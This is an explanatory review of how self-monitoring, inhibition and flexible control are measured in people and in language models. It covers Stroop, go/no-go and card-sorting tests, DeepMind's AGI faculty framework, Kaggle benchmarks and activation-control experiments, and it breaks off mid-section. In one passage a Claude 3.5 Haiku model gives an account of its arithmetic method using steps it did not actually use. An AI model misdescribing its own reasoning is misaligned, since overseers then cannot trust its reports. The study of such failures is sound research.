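# Measuring self-monitoring, inhibition and flexible control in AI systems

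## The three control capacities and how they are tested in people

Self-monitoring, inhibition and flexible control are abilities by which a person, an animal or a machine regulates its own behaviour. Psychologists have long measured them with short, repetitive tasks, such as naming the colour of some ink, pressing a key for one arrow but not for another, or sorting cards by an unexplained rule. Much of this work concerns executive functions, the abilities that steer thought and action towards a goal. Adele Diamond, in the review *Executive Functions* (2012), counts inhibition, working memory and cognitive flexibility as the core ones. Self-monitoring is mainly studied in the related literature on metacognition, the knowledge and regulation of one's own thinking. Here, "control capacity" means any of the three abilities, and refers to a system's control over itself, not people's control over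 AI.

Since 2024, researchers have given the same kinds of tests to language models, the programs that generate text piece by piece, and to the software agents built on them. Researchers don't yet know whether the scores measure the strength of abilities that the models really have, or whether those abilities fall into the groups that psychologists use for people.

### Why these capacities bear on agency

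In *An agency-based model of executive and metacognitive regulation* (2024), the psychologist Michael Tomasello bases a theory of agency on the difference between things that only react and things that can check, stop or redirect themselves. His examples of reflexive behaviour are breathing and swallowing, in which a stimulus triggers a response. This works well when both the stimulus and the response were predictable over the course of evolution. When they were not, an organism does better if it can compare its situation with its goal and adjust. Tomasello's computational model for this is the feedback control system, and his examples of such systems include thermostats.

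Feedback alone is evidently a low bar, and Tomasello puts two further tiers above it. On the executive tier, the agent represents several possible actions, chooses one and suppresses the others before acting. On the metacognitive tier, it monitors and controls that executive process. His evidence for the executive tier comes partly from a well-known mistake that infants make. An eight-month-old finds a toy under cloth A, then watches an adult put it under cloth B, and often reaches for A anyway. Infants search reliably in the new place only at around eleven months. Tomasello thinks the younger infant simply goes for an attractive opportunity without choosing between the cloths, though he grants that it would not be wholly wrong to call the mistake a failure of inhibition. The same mistake therefore fits two accounts of what the infant lacks, and this kind of ambiguity recurs with adults and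 machines. Theories of agency differ on whether a system that can regulate itself to a small degree is therefore an agent to a small degree.

### What the three terms mean

Self-monitoring is tracking the state or quality of one's own processing. Someone at a pub quiz who has written "Sydney" for the capital of Australia is self-monitoring when they suspect that the answer is wrong. Crossing it out because of that suspicion is metacognitive control, which means changing what one does based on self-monitoring.

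Inhibition is withholding or overriding a prepotent response, the one that habit or training has made strongest, in favour of the one the goal requires. For example, a visitor from Paris stepping off a London kerb has to look right first, despite years of looking left. Diamond's review counts both holding back an action and shutting out a distraction as inhibition, though the two are rather different.

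Flexible control is changing one's rule or strategy when the task or the feedback changes. For example, a commuter shows flexible control by switching to the bus after the train fails to appear three mornings in a row. *Executive functions* (Diamond, 2020) describes the whole family of capacities as what people need when going on autopilot would be unwise or impossible.

Nearly every test of the three capacities also depends on working memory, the ability to hold information in mind and work on it, if only because participants must remember the instructions while something else competes for their attention. The boundaries between these capacities are also not fully settled. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, treats metacognition and executive functions as separate faculties but notes that some researchers count metacognitive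 control among the executive functions. Tomasello objects that the usual list of executive functions mixes different kinds of things, because inhibition is a process, working memory is a workspace in which processes run, and flexibility is a trait.

### One trial of each test

In the Stroop task, participants see a colour word printed in coloured ink and have to name the ink colour. *Executive Functions in Alzheimer Disease*, a review of clinical research, describes the two standard kinds of trial. In a congruent trial, the word RED appears in red ink, so reading the word and naming the ink give the same answer. In an incongruent trial, RED appears in green ink, and the participant has to hold back "red" to answer "green", because reading comes more spontaneously than naming a colour. Researchers measure the difference in performance between the two kinds of trial. Adults rarely answer wrong,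 and much of the difference is that they respond more slowly on incongruent trials. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compare 54 language models with human data in which accuracy falls only from 97.6% on congruent trials to 92.5% on incongruent ones.

In the flanker task, the conflict comes from neighbouring arrows instead of a word. A row of five arrows appears, the middle one pointing right and the other four pointing left, and the participant must answer "right". On a congruent trial, all five point the same way. Researchers then calculate the difference in reaction time or accuracy between the two conditions, as in *Acute Sleep Restriction Has Differential Effects on Components of Attention*.

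Go/no-go tests whether a person can refrain from acting at all. The trial protocol *Effectiveness of a five-component multimodal intervention on executive function in children* has a typical design. A child presses the left or right key when the corresponding arrow appears and does nothing when the arrow points up. Of 300 trials, 220 call for a press and only 80 for restraint, and each arrow stays on the screen for half a second. The imbalance and the pace build up a habit of pressing, and a press on an upward arrow counts as a false alarm. The investigators exclude anyone who responds correctly on fewer than half of the go trials, which is sensible, since a child who never touched the keys would otherwise look perfectly restrained. A common score guards against the same problem by using both kinds of trial:

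d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve. Someone who presses on 80% of go trials and 20% of no-go trials gets a d′ of about 1.7. The score is zero for anyone who presses at the same rate on both kinds of trial, regardless of how many false alarms they make.

The n-back task is mainly a test of working memory. The participant watches a stream of letters and judges whether each one matches the letter a fixed number of places earlier. Hou and colleagues give a 2-back example with the letters G, V and g. The correct answer for the third letter is "match", because it repeats the first and case is ignored. If the next letter were another G, the correct answer would be "no match", because the letter two places back is V, but "match" would be tempting because the participant has just seen a g. Psychologists call such an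 item a lure, and rejecting it takes something like inhibition as well as memory.

The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test measures flexible control. The participant sees four option cards, say one red triangle, two green stars, three yellow crosses and four blue circles, and has to match a new card to one of them. If the new card shows three green circles, it matches the stars by colour, the crosses by number and the circles by shape. Nobody tells the participant which rule applies. She tries colour and hears "wrong", tries number on the next card and hears "right", and continues with number. After a set number of correct matches in a row, the rule changes without warning, and she can tell only because she hears "wrong" when she follows the old rule.

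Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, use a version in which five correct matches in a row complete a rule. They score each completed rule as five divided by the number of guesses it took, give an unfinished rule zero, and average over all the rules. A rule completed in five guesses scores 1, and one completed in ten scores 0.5. Even a faultless sorter will normally get the first card after a rule change wrong, and so will usually need six guesses and score about 0.83. The eleven human participants averaged 0.78, which is close to that score. Haznitrama and colleagues also count two kinds of error that a single accuracy figure would not distinguish. A perseverative response follows a rule that feedback has already shown to be wrong, while a failure to maintain set is a lapse after the participant has found the right rule.

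To test self-monitoring, the experimenter asks a question and then asks how sure the participant is of the answer. These ratings are used to assess two separate things, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely average confidence matches average accuracy. Discrimination is whether confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones. A common measure of discrimination is the type-2 AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer carries more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with 0.5 as chance. A person who gets half the questions right, and who reports 90% confidence on every right answer and 80% on every wrong one, is badly overconfident but has a perfect AUROC of 1. In the human study that Hou and colleagues use for comparison, people answered 72% of two-choice questions correctly, reported 79% confidence on average and had an AUROC of 0.71.

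People can also bet on their judgements instead of rating their confidence in them. In one experiment that Hou and colleagues adapted, participants judged whether strings of letters obeyed a hidden grammar, then bet one or two sweets on each judgement. If a person's larger bets fall mostly on correct judgements, they have some information about which judgements to trust, even if they can't express their confidence as a number.

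Tests match capacities less closely than these descriptions may suggest. *Executive functions in adults*, a review of computerised tests, classes five flanker tasks as measures of cognitive flexibility, while *Influence of enhanced nutrition and psychosocial stimulation in early childhood* uses a flanker task as its measure of inhibitory control. A test's label records what its users take it to measure. How well the test measures that capacity is its construct validity, which needs separate evidence.

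### Monitoring without control, and control without monitoring

The usual framework for relating self-monitoring to action comes from *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990), a chapter about how people learn and remember. It divides cognition into an object level, which does work such as memorising a word or retrieving a name, and a meta-level, which contains a model of the object level. Monitoring is the flow of information up from the object level to update that model. Control is the flow of information down to start, continue or end what the object level is doing. Nelson and Narens compare monitoring to listening through a telephone handset and control to speaking into it.

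A student preparing for an exam illustrates the cycle. She decides how well she needs to know each item, then studies one for a while. She then judges how well she knows it, which is monitoring, and decides whether to keep studying it or move on to the next item, which is control.

Nelson and Narens argue that monitoring has to be logically independent of control, even if the two usually go together in human psychology, because control alone, like speaking into a handset, gives no information about the other end. They describe a "spylike" mechanism that has information about a system but no power over it, like a time traveller who may watch history but not alter it. A mechanism can also issue commands without feedback, as a sprinkler on a timer does when it runs in the rain.

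Even when both flows are operating, the result can be poor. Nelson and Narens report an experiment in which students studied each item until they were sure they would recall everything in the coming test, but then recalled only 49%. The students judged their own progress and acted on that judgement, but stopped studying far too early.

This independence matters for testing because a confidence rating on its own measures only the upward flow. Observing the downward flow requires a choice that affects the answer. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) adapts such a choice for language models from earlier work on human memory. After each answer, the model must either keep it or withdraw it. The measure is the withdrawal rate on wrong answers minus the withdrawal rate on right ones. A system that withdraws 40% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones scores 30 percentage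 points. A system that keeps or withdraws every answer scores zero. A zero does not show whether the system lacked information about which answers were wrong or had it and did not use it.

Nelson and Narens also treat introspective reports as data to be explained, rather than assuming they are true. They study the reports as a specialist in optics studies a telescope, to find out where it is accurate and where it distorts. This approach suits language models at least as well as people, because we can check whether a model's confidence tracks its errors without first deciding whether the model is sincere.

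### Batteries, graded scores and clusters

A battery is a set of tests given together to produce a profile of scores. The profile can show, for instance, that a person has ordinary inhibition but poor flexibility, which no single test could reveal.

A graded score measures how much of a capacity a person or system has, rather than only whether they pass or fail. Raw scores from different tests are on different scales, so 0.78 on card sorting cannot be compared directly with a d′ of 1.7. To put them on a common scale, Burnell and colleagues propose giving the same tasks to a broad sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education and reporting the percentage of those people whom the AI system outperforms.

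Research on people gives two reasons for caution about such scores. First, repeatable scores need not be valid. In an early experiment, Nelson and Narens found that participants were highly consistent in judging which forgotten items they would later recognise, but the judgements had almost no power to predict what they did recognise. Second, an effect can be robust without being useful for ranking people, a point Hou and colleagues take from earlier work by Craig Hedge, Georgina Powell and Petroc Sumner. If nearly everybody slows down by about the same amount on incongruent Stroop trials, the slowing is beyond doubt but is little help in identifying who has more inhibition.

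A cluster is a group of abilities whose scores rise and fall together across people, or across systems, more than they do with abilities outside the group. Hou and colleagues measure this as the average correlation between tests in the same group minus the average correlation between tests in different groups. Suppose Stroop and flanker scores correlate at 0.5, and each correlates at 0.2 with a memory test. The difference is 0.3, which is some evidence that the two conflict tasks belong together. A difference of zero would mean that tests in the same group correlate no more strongly, on average, than tests in different groups. Psychologists have looked for clusters among human executive functions in this general way, and the most influential work is by Akira Miyake and colleagues. Because a cluster is a pattern across a population, it can't be found by testing one individual.

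Whether a capacity is present, how much of it there is, and whether it belongs to a group of related capacities are separate questions, though writers on AI often conflate them. In a go/no-go task, a participant who makes no false alarms may have excellent inhibition, or may never have felt any pull towards pressing the key, in which case the test has not engaged inhibition and cannot show whether it is present. If two people do feel the pull and have false-alarm rates of 5% and 20%, comparing them is a question of amount. Those rates don't show whether the better performer will also do better on the Stroop task, which depends on whether the capacities are grouped. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (De Langis, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports an example of this in language models. Most of the models tested exceeded human norms on working memory, but greater working memory did not go with better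 performance on other executive tasks.

### How a language model sits the test

A language model takes in text, and for some models also images, and returns text, so researchers have to rewrite each test. In the Stroop task of Hou and colleagues, a written colour label replaces the ink, so the model receives both the word and its colour as text. In go/no-go, the model answers PRESS or WITHHOLD. Haznitrama and colleagues run card sorting in two forms, one with pictures of the cards and one with written descriptions. The picture form also tests vision, so a model may fail it by misreading a card that it would otherwise have sorted correctly.

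A model can usually reread what a person would have to remember. It has no memory of earlier turns unless the software supplies them again, so in tests that depend on earlier trials, researchers include the record of those trials in the prompt. In the n-back task of Hou and colleagues, the earlier letters and the model's own earlier answers stay visible throughout. Haznitrama and colleagues accept that this removes the burden of remembering, but they argue that card sorting still works as a test because the rule never appears in the record and the model has to infer it from the feedback. When their human participants could also consult the history, the average card-sorting score rose from 0.78 to 0.84.

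Cacioli, by contrast, presents each item alone, with no earlier items in the context. This affects tests of inhibition in particular, because in people a long run of go trials builds the urge to press during the session. When a model is given each item alone, any prepotent response has to come from its training.

Reaction time, the main measure in much of the human work, is not used for models because, as Burnell and colleagues point out, a model's speed depends partly on hardware and network connections. Researchers mostly measure accuracy instead. Hou and colleagues also set each model's temperature, the amount of randomness in its choice of words, to zero and took one response per step, so their results lack the spread of answers that repeated human trials produce. An experimenter can ask either a person or a model for a confidence rating, but with a model can often also read the probability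 it assigned to each possible answer, which may not match the rating.

Many recent models can also produce intermediate reasoning, usually called thinking, before they answer. Researchers can switch it off in some models or limit its length in tokens, the word fragments that models process. Of the 54 models that Hou and colleagues tested, 51 answered directly and three used a built-in thinking stage. Haznitrama and colleagues allowed up to 4,000 tokens of thinking on every turn of the card-sorting test. Whether a model thinks before answering matters a lot in a test of inhibition, because the human version relies on giving participants no time to reflect.

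Finally, a test may cover more than the model itself. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions and turns it into an agent. It might keep notes on which sorting rules have failed, or run a separate check on every answer before releasing it. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system because that is what people will use, but they acknowledge that the same model then earns different scores in different harnesses. They suggest that the human comparison group should at least work with the same tools.

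## The view that human test batteries can grade AI systems

Some researchers think that tests designed for people can also grade AI systems, provided that both take them under the same conditions. Burnell and colleagues set out this view in detail in their Google DeepMind framework for measuring progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that can match people across the whole range of mental abilities. Self-control has long been part of the idea of AGI. They quote a 2007 book, edited by Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, that describes AGI systems as having "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", along with the ability to solve many kinds of problem.

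The case for human tests begins with the public debate, in which people use "AGI" for very different systems. Burnell and colleagues think this lack of clarity leads people to overhype some AI tools and underestimate others. Human abilities offer a more stable point of comparison, because psychologists have spent decades finding tasks that separate one ability from another. Test results can also count against people's expectations. Someone who thinks a model is an excellent judge of its own answers would have to explain why it ranked below most adults on a test of that ability, and a sceptic would have to explain why it ranked above them.

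### The ten faculties

The framework has ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these. Burnell and colleagues hypothesise that a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten will probably fail at some real tasks that most people can do.

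They list the following abilities under the two faculties that matter most here.

| Faculty | Abilities |
|---|---|
| Metacognition: knowledge | Knowing one's limitations, how one learns, what one remembers and how one tends to behave |
| Metacognition: monitoring | Estimating whether an answer or action will be right, judging one's progress in learning, noticing errors, judging where information came from |
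| Metacognition: control | Correcting errors, choosing a learning strategy |
| Executive functions | Setting and maintaining goals, planning, inhibitory control, cognitive flexibility, resolving conflicts between goals or responses, working memory |

All three control capacities are on the list, but inhibition is split between two faculties. Holding back a habitual response is an executive function, while ignoring a distracting sight or sound is "perceptual inhibition", which comes under attention. A go/no-go test would therefore count towards executive functions, and a flanker test could reasonably count towards attention. A single score for inhibition in the broad sense would have to combine results from both.

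### Why score what a system does

Burnell and colleagues score what a system accomplishes, regardless of how it does so. This lets them compare systems with very different designs without prescribing how to build one. For example, they treat "short-term memory" and "long-term memory" as names for mechanisms in the human brain that may have no counterpart in a machine. A machine can still keep track of information over time, and a test can measure how well it does so.

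There is also a practical reason to grade systems by their test results. Developers often don't disclose how a new system works, and its parts may be hard to separate. If grading required knowing how a system works, outsiders could not grade many of the systems people use.

This policy works better for some abilities than others. If a system multiplies correctly, it can multiply, however it gets the answer. But a correct answer involves inhibition only if the system had to overcome a habitual response, and the answer alone does not show whether it did.

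### Three stages of testing

The first stage is to test the system on many tasks, each aimed at a specific ability. Burnell and colleagues want these tasks to be held out, meaning that developers and their models have not seen them. A model trained on the items or a winning strategy could score well without having the general ability. The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test carries this risk because anyone can look up how it works. Burnell and colleagues also want an independent third party to audit the tasks and results. They want each faculty tested in several formats because the quirks of a single format can raise or lower scores for both people and machines.

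The second stage is to give the same tasks to a representative sample of educated adults, with the same instructions, examples, response format and tools. Burnell and colleagues sample widely to capture the range of human ability. They include only educated adults because real tasks often need knowledge and skills that people develop through schooling and fully acquire only in adulthood.

The third stage is to build a profile that shows the system's percentile for each faculty, meaning the percentage of these people it outperforms.

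### From right and wrong answers to a graded score

To build the profile, researchers need one score per faculty for every person and every system. The simplest method is to combine the results of all the tasks in that faculty. Burnell and colleagues suggest that an item-response model could be more robust and informative. A model of this kind estimates the difficulty of the test items and the ability of the test-takers together. A standard version is:

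P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty on the same scale, and a is how sharply the item separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is one half.

Suppose a system has inhibition ability θ = 1 and takes two go/no-go items, both with a = 1.5. The easy item requires restraint after three presses in a row and has difficulty b = −1. The hard item requires restraint after a hundred presses and has difficulty b = 2. For the easy item, a(θ − b) = 1.5 × 2 = 3, which gives a 95% chance of a correct answer. For the hard item, a(θ − b) = 1.5 × (−1) = −1.5, which gives an 18% chance.

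Researchers observe only right and wrong answers, so they estimate the values of θ, a and b that best fit those answers. This is most useful when systems have taken different items. Suppose two systems each get half of their answers right, but the first took only items like the easy one and the second took only items like the hard one. Their raw accuracy is the same, but their estimated abilities are −1 and 2, respectively.

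If human ability (θ) follows a normal curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a system at θ = 1 outperforms about 84% of people. This comparison requires the test items to work the same way for people and AI systems, a condition called measurement invariance. It also requires a fairly precise estimate of θ. With a standard error of 0.5, the 95% interval runs from about the 51st percentile to the 98th.

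Burnell and colleagues want every score to come with an estimate of its uncertainty, and they name three main sources of uncertainty. The tasks may be poor or too similar, they may fail to isolate the ability they are meant to test, and a system may answer the same question differently each time. More items and repeated runs can reduce random variation but do not help if the task measures the wrong thing.

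Random variation also matters in its own right. A system with a 95% chance of holding back on each attempt will get through ten independent attempts without a mistake only about 60% of the time. In November 2026, Google DeepMind launched a benchmark for this kind of reliability. Its 544 prompts test whether models answer simple, everyday questions correctly every time rather than just once (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

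### What a profile shows that an average hides

The following percentiles are invented.

| Faculty | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 70 | 72 |
| Generation | 90 | 75 |
| Attention | 65 | 70 |
| Learning | 60 | 69 |
| Memory | 95 | 76 |
| Reasoning | 90 | 74 |
| Metacognition | 15 | 68 |
| Executive functions | 70 | 71 |
| Problem solving | 88 | 73 |
| Social cognition | 77 | 72 |
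| Average | 72 | 72 |

Systems A and B have the same average, but most people are better than System A at metacognition. System A would probably give well-reasoned answers from an excellent memory but give little indication of which ones to doubt. Burnell and colleagues would say it has a significant cognitive weakness, because it falls below the human median on at least one faculty. System B is above the median on all ten faculties, so they would expect it to perform well in many real situations.

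A faculty score is also a summary and can hide a weakness in the same way. System A's 70 for executive functions could be the average of 95 for planning, 90 for goals, 90 for working memory, 70 for resolving conflicts, 55 for flexibility and 20 for inhibition. Anyone deciding whether to trust System A to hold back would need to see all six scores.

Percentiles can also exaggerate small differences when most people do well. If nearly all adults get 95 to 99 of 100 no-go items right, a system that gets 94 ranks near the bottom and one that gets 99 ranks near the top. The battery therefore needs some tasks that are hard for people, as Burnell and colleagues recommend.

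They also say that a system above the median on all ten faculties can match at least half of the human sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but the system could outperform a much smaller share of people on all ten at once. If the faculties were unrelated in people, a system just above the median on each would outperform only about one person in a thousand on all ten. Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the real share would be higher, but it could still be well below half.

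### A definition of AGI built on a theory of human intelligence

Burnell and colleagues present profiles of hypothetical systems, but Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) had already scored two real ones in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as AI whose abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult, and use Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory to specify those abilities. Psychologists developed this classification of human abilities over more than a century, largely through factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well or badly.

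The definition has ten components, each worth 10% of the total: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing and speed. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Newer models have since replaced both.

These figures are points out of 100, not percentiles, so GPT-5's score of 57 does not mean that it outperformed 57% of people. The total also hides very uneven scores, with full marks for mathematics and none for long-term memory storage.

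Control capacities make up only a small part of the total score, and no component covers inhibition or metacognition. Hendrycks and colleagues cover flexible control with a card-sorting test of "adaptation", the ability to infer an unstated rule from feedback. Adaptation and planning are each worth one point out of 100, and GPT-5 earned the point for planning but not the one for adaptation. Working memory is worth ten points, and its tests include a version of the n-back task with both images and sounds. GPT-5 scored four of the ten.

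The definition comes closest to measuring self-monitoring with its four points for avoiding hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. One example question asks about Napoleon's strategy in his South African campaign, though he never campaigned in South Africa. Neither model got any of the four points. A model might avoid this trap by noticing that it has no memory of such a campaign, which would be self-monitoring, or simply by having the right facts about Napoleon, and it would get the same score either way.

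Hendrycks and colleagues weight the ten components equally to favour breadth, but this does not weight the abilities within them equally. A model that went from failing card sorting to doing it perfectly would gain one point, while a model that made the same leap in mathematics would gain ten. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a critique of several ways to settle claims about AGI, argues that although the human theory has its own scientific history, the choices of how to adapt the tests for AI, how to weight them and what counts as a pass are discretionary and need separate disclosure.

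Burnell and colleagues think that earlier proposals, including this one, don't cover the full breadth of human cognition or compare AI robustly with people. Their own framework gives the control capacities more prominence, since metacognition and executive functions are two of its ten faculties. But Hendrycks and colleagues have published scores for named models, which others can check and dispute.

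### What the Kaggle hackathon produced

Most of the tests the framework needs did not exist when Burnell and colleagues published it, so in March 2026 Google DeepMind launched a competition with Kaggle, a platform for data-science contests. In the launch post, Burnell and colleagues invited entries for the five faculties where they saw the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Entrants had until 16 April to build a benchmark and try it on a set of leading models. The prizes totalled $200,000, half for the top two entries in each track and half for four grand prizes.

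One of the grand prizes went to GAUGE, a metacognition benchmark, according to *Eros GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize* (2026), a press release from the winners' employer, Eros Innovation. GAUGE measures how accurately a model judges its own confidence, whether it behaves differently when unsure, for instance by declining to answer, and whether the two are connected. It therefore covers metacognitive control as well as self-monitoring. The winners tested eight models from four families on mathematics, logic and factual knowledge, but the press release gives no scores.

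*The Metacognitive Probe* (Oliveira, 2026), which presents another metacognition benchmark on Kaggle, warns that its five tests are broad probes of calibration and "not a validated metacognition scale".

One of the winners in the executive-functions track was Turn Bench, a set of simple turn-based games. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by one of its two creators, describes the project. He had first planned a metacognition test in which models would bet on their answers, because a model that reports well-calibrated confidence may still ignore it when deciding what to do. If a correct answer wins £1, a wrong one loses £3 and abstaining costs nothing, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 75%, so the choice reveals something about the model's confidence. This inference works only if the model chooses so as to maximise its average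 winnings, since an unusually cautious model would abstain even when fairly sure.

The games he built instead change partway through. In the Farm Games, the player either gathers resources each turn or spends several turns building a farm that will produce them automatically. When the goal shifts, the player may need a new strategy. In one game, a Claude Haiku model spent five days on a farm that it could no longer complete in time. It correctly wrote that this had been a critical mistake, but then added "I must finish what I started" and kept building.

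In the Battle Games, the player has three creatures and has to discover which types beat which. A Qwen3-30B model found an ideal match on its third turn, then spent about ten turns rechecking the alternatives. By the time it settled on a choice, the types' strengths had reversed, and it did not explore again. The creator attributes this to poor working memory and flexibility. Burnell and colleagues want a task to isolate one ability, and if the creator is right, this game does not do so.

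Five people tried the games and found them quite trivial. This suggests that the models' mistakes weren't caused by the games being very hard, but five people are far from a representative baseline. With a group that small, a percentile can only move in steps of 20. Turn Bench's creator also doubts how much the scores reveal about a model's abilities, since they depend partly on how well the prompt draws those abilities out. He thinks a good test should either closely resemble real use or give stable results when the prompt and context change, and he says Turn Bench does neither.

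Another entrant in the same track, described in *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), tested planning differently, by having the model schedule employees' shifts. A computer program calculates the best possible schedule, and the model gets a graded score based on how close it comes, so no human volunteers are needed. But a schedule that is 90% as good as the best one could be better or worse than most people's, and researchers could only find out which by testing a human sample.

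All of this work advances the first stage of the framework, the tasks. None of these accounts describes the large, representative human sample that the second stage needs to produce a percentile profile.

### Limits that the DeepMind authors admit

Burnell and colleagues call their list of faculties a starting point. They think some aspects of human cognition are probably irrelevant to AI systems, and that AI systems will probably develop abilities that don't fit the list. Some AI systems already have abilities that people lack, such as sensing their surroundings with lidar, which measures distance with laser light. A human baseline is of little help in grading these abilities.

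They also recognise that tools can change what a test measures. If a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures searching rather than memory. They think researchers will have to decide which tools to allow in each test.

The framework also covers only capabilities, while behaviour depends on propensities too, such as a system's willingness to take risks. This matters particularly for self-control. Participants in a go/no-go test are told to hold back, so a good score shows that a system can do so when told to. An agent working through someone's email may have to hold back without being told, and whether it does depends partly on its propensities. Burnell and colleagues regard propensities as critical for deployment decisions but leave them for other work.

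Finally, they say there are good theoretical reasons to expect each faculty to matter in practice, but that researchers have yet to demonstrate the connection. For example, a system that can't plan would probably struggle with long tasks, but nobody can yet predict how much from its percentile. They therefore want anyone deploying a system to test it on the work it will do. They see cognitive tests mainly as a way to explain a system's failures and improve it.

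## The view that a control capacity must be identified by its mechanism

Burnell and colleagues grade a system on what it accomplishes, regardless of how it does it. The main argument against this is that different processes can produce the same score, and inhibition and self-monitoring are names for processes, so a score alone can't show that a system has them.

Different processes can lead to the same result. Someone who takes off their glasses so that the words in a Stroop test blur can still name the ink colours, but doesn't have to inhibit reading the words. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from earlier research in which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly added 36 and 59, partly through an internal process that responds to sums near 92. When the researchers asked about its method,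 it described steps that it had not used, so neither its answer nor its explanation revealed how it had done the sum.

Park (2026), in *Position*, makes a similar point about reasoning. A person can work out 17 × 6 by understanding what multiplication means. A language model may write out similar steps and reach 102, but Park compares it to someone moving beads on an abacus by learned rules, with no grasp of the numbers. Park therefore considers failure more informative than success. If a model fails a problem that needs exactly the knowledge it has just used on a similar one, it probably isn't reasoning from that knowledge. If it later succeeds, its developer may simply have added such problems to the training data.

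The claim that inhibition is a process is harder to assess, because "process" can mean two things. It could mean the particular mechanism by which human brains hold back a response, in which case almost no machine could have inhibition, whatever it did. Or it could mean any process in which the response a goal requires overrides a strong competing one. A machine could do that in many ways, and the main question would be whether there was a strong competing response to override. On either reading, the argument is about what a score can prove, and it does not show that models lack inhibition or self-monitoring.

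### Conflict monitoring in people

The best-known account of how people manage this is the conflict-monitoring theory that Matthew Botvinick and colleagues published in 2001. In their theory, one process detects that two responses are competing, and another strengthens the processing that the task requires.

Take the word RED in green ink. The word activates the response "red" and the ink activates "green". Botvinick and colleagues simulated this on a computer, with the conflict between two responses proportional to the product of their activations:

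conflict ∝ a(red) × a(green)

Conflict is the product of the two responses' activations. It is 0.09 when the activations are 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.30 when they are 0.6 and 0.5, so it is high only when both responses are strong. High conflict on one trial increases attention to the ink colour on the next, so the word interferes less.

The theory explains why an incongruent trial slows people down less when it follows another incongruent trial, a pattern psychologists had already noticed. Later researchers attributed some of this effect to repeated stimuli, so it supports the theory less strongly than it first seemed to.

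The theory also gives researchers something specific to look for in a machine. A system that always paid close attention to colour could do well on a Stroop test without a conflict detector, and researchers couldn't tell this from its average score. They might be able to tell from the effect of trial order, but that effect can only appear if earlier trials can influence later ones. A test that presents each item alone, as Cacioli's does, therefore can't detect it.

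### Teaching models to report and shift their activations

Researchers can look inside a language model much more easily than inside a brain. As a model processes text, each of its layers computes thousands of numbers, called activations. A direction is a set of weights, one for each activation, that combines them into one score. For example, if a layer had only three activations, 4, −1 and 3, and the weights were 0.5, 1 and 0, the score would be 2 − 1 + 0 = 1.

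Li and colleagues tested whether a model can track such scores, borrowing the idea from neurofeedback, in which people watch a live signal from their own brain and try to change it. They used Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, which are now old, and 1,200 short first-person descriptions of acceptable or unacceptable behaviour.

They used half of these sentences to choose directions. One direction, which can be called the moral direction, best separated acceptable from unacceptable behaviour. The others were principal components, most of which have no clear meaning. The first is the direction along which the activations vary most from sentence to sentence, and each later one captures less of the variation.

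The model's own activations then determined the labels for the other half. For each sentence, Li and colleagues averaged the activations over all its tokens, computed the score along one direction, and assigned a 1 if the score was above the median and a 0 otherwise. They gave the model up to 256 labelled sentences and described each label as a score of the activation of its "brain", without identifying the direction.

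In the reporting task, models had to label a new sentence. Li and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the number of examples. The models learned the moral direction fastest and reported it best, and they did better on early principal components than on late ones. They still did much worse than a simple classifier with full access to the activations, so the activations contained a lot of information that the models didn't report.

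In the control task, the model had to shift its activations towards one of the labels. Under explicit control, it had to do this by writing a new sentence, and under implicit control, while processing a random sentence it was given. Li and colleagues measured the effect as the difference between the average scores when the model aimed for 1 and when it aimed for 0, divided by the scores' standard deviation. Models succeeded to some extent in both conditions, but the effect was much smaller under implicit control. It was generally larger in bigger models and deeper layers.

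When the model tried to shift its activations along one direction, they often shifted along others too. Li and colleagues therefore divided the effect on the intended direction by the average effect across directions. The ratio was above 1 for the principal components they tested up to the 32nd, and below 1 for the 128th and 512th, so they estimate that the model can control between 32 and 128 dimensions. The estimate depends on their choice of 1 as the cut-off, but the controllable dimensions are clearly a small part of the whole space.

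It is less clear that the models were monitoring themselves. A sentence and its context determine the activations, so the labels also carry information about the text. A model could learn that sentences about helping people get a 1 and sentences about stealing get a 0 without monitoring its activations, and another model might do just as well from the same examples. Explicit control has a similar explanation, since writing a kind sentence produces the activations that go with kind sentences. Implicit control is harder to explain this way because the model doesn't choose the words, but its activations could still shift because it is preparing to write something similar. Li and colleagues don't claim that their method reveals abilities beyond ordinary learning from examples.

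### Injecting a concept and asking whether the model notices

Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, avoided part of this problem in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) by changing a model's activations while leaving the text alone. He calls this method concept injection. To inject "bread", he records the activations when the model reads "Tell me about bread" and subtracts the average activations for other words. He then adds the difference to the model's activations during a different conversation, in which he has told the model that he may inject a thought and asks whether it detects one and what it is about.

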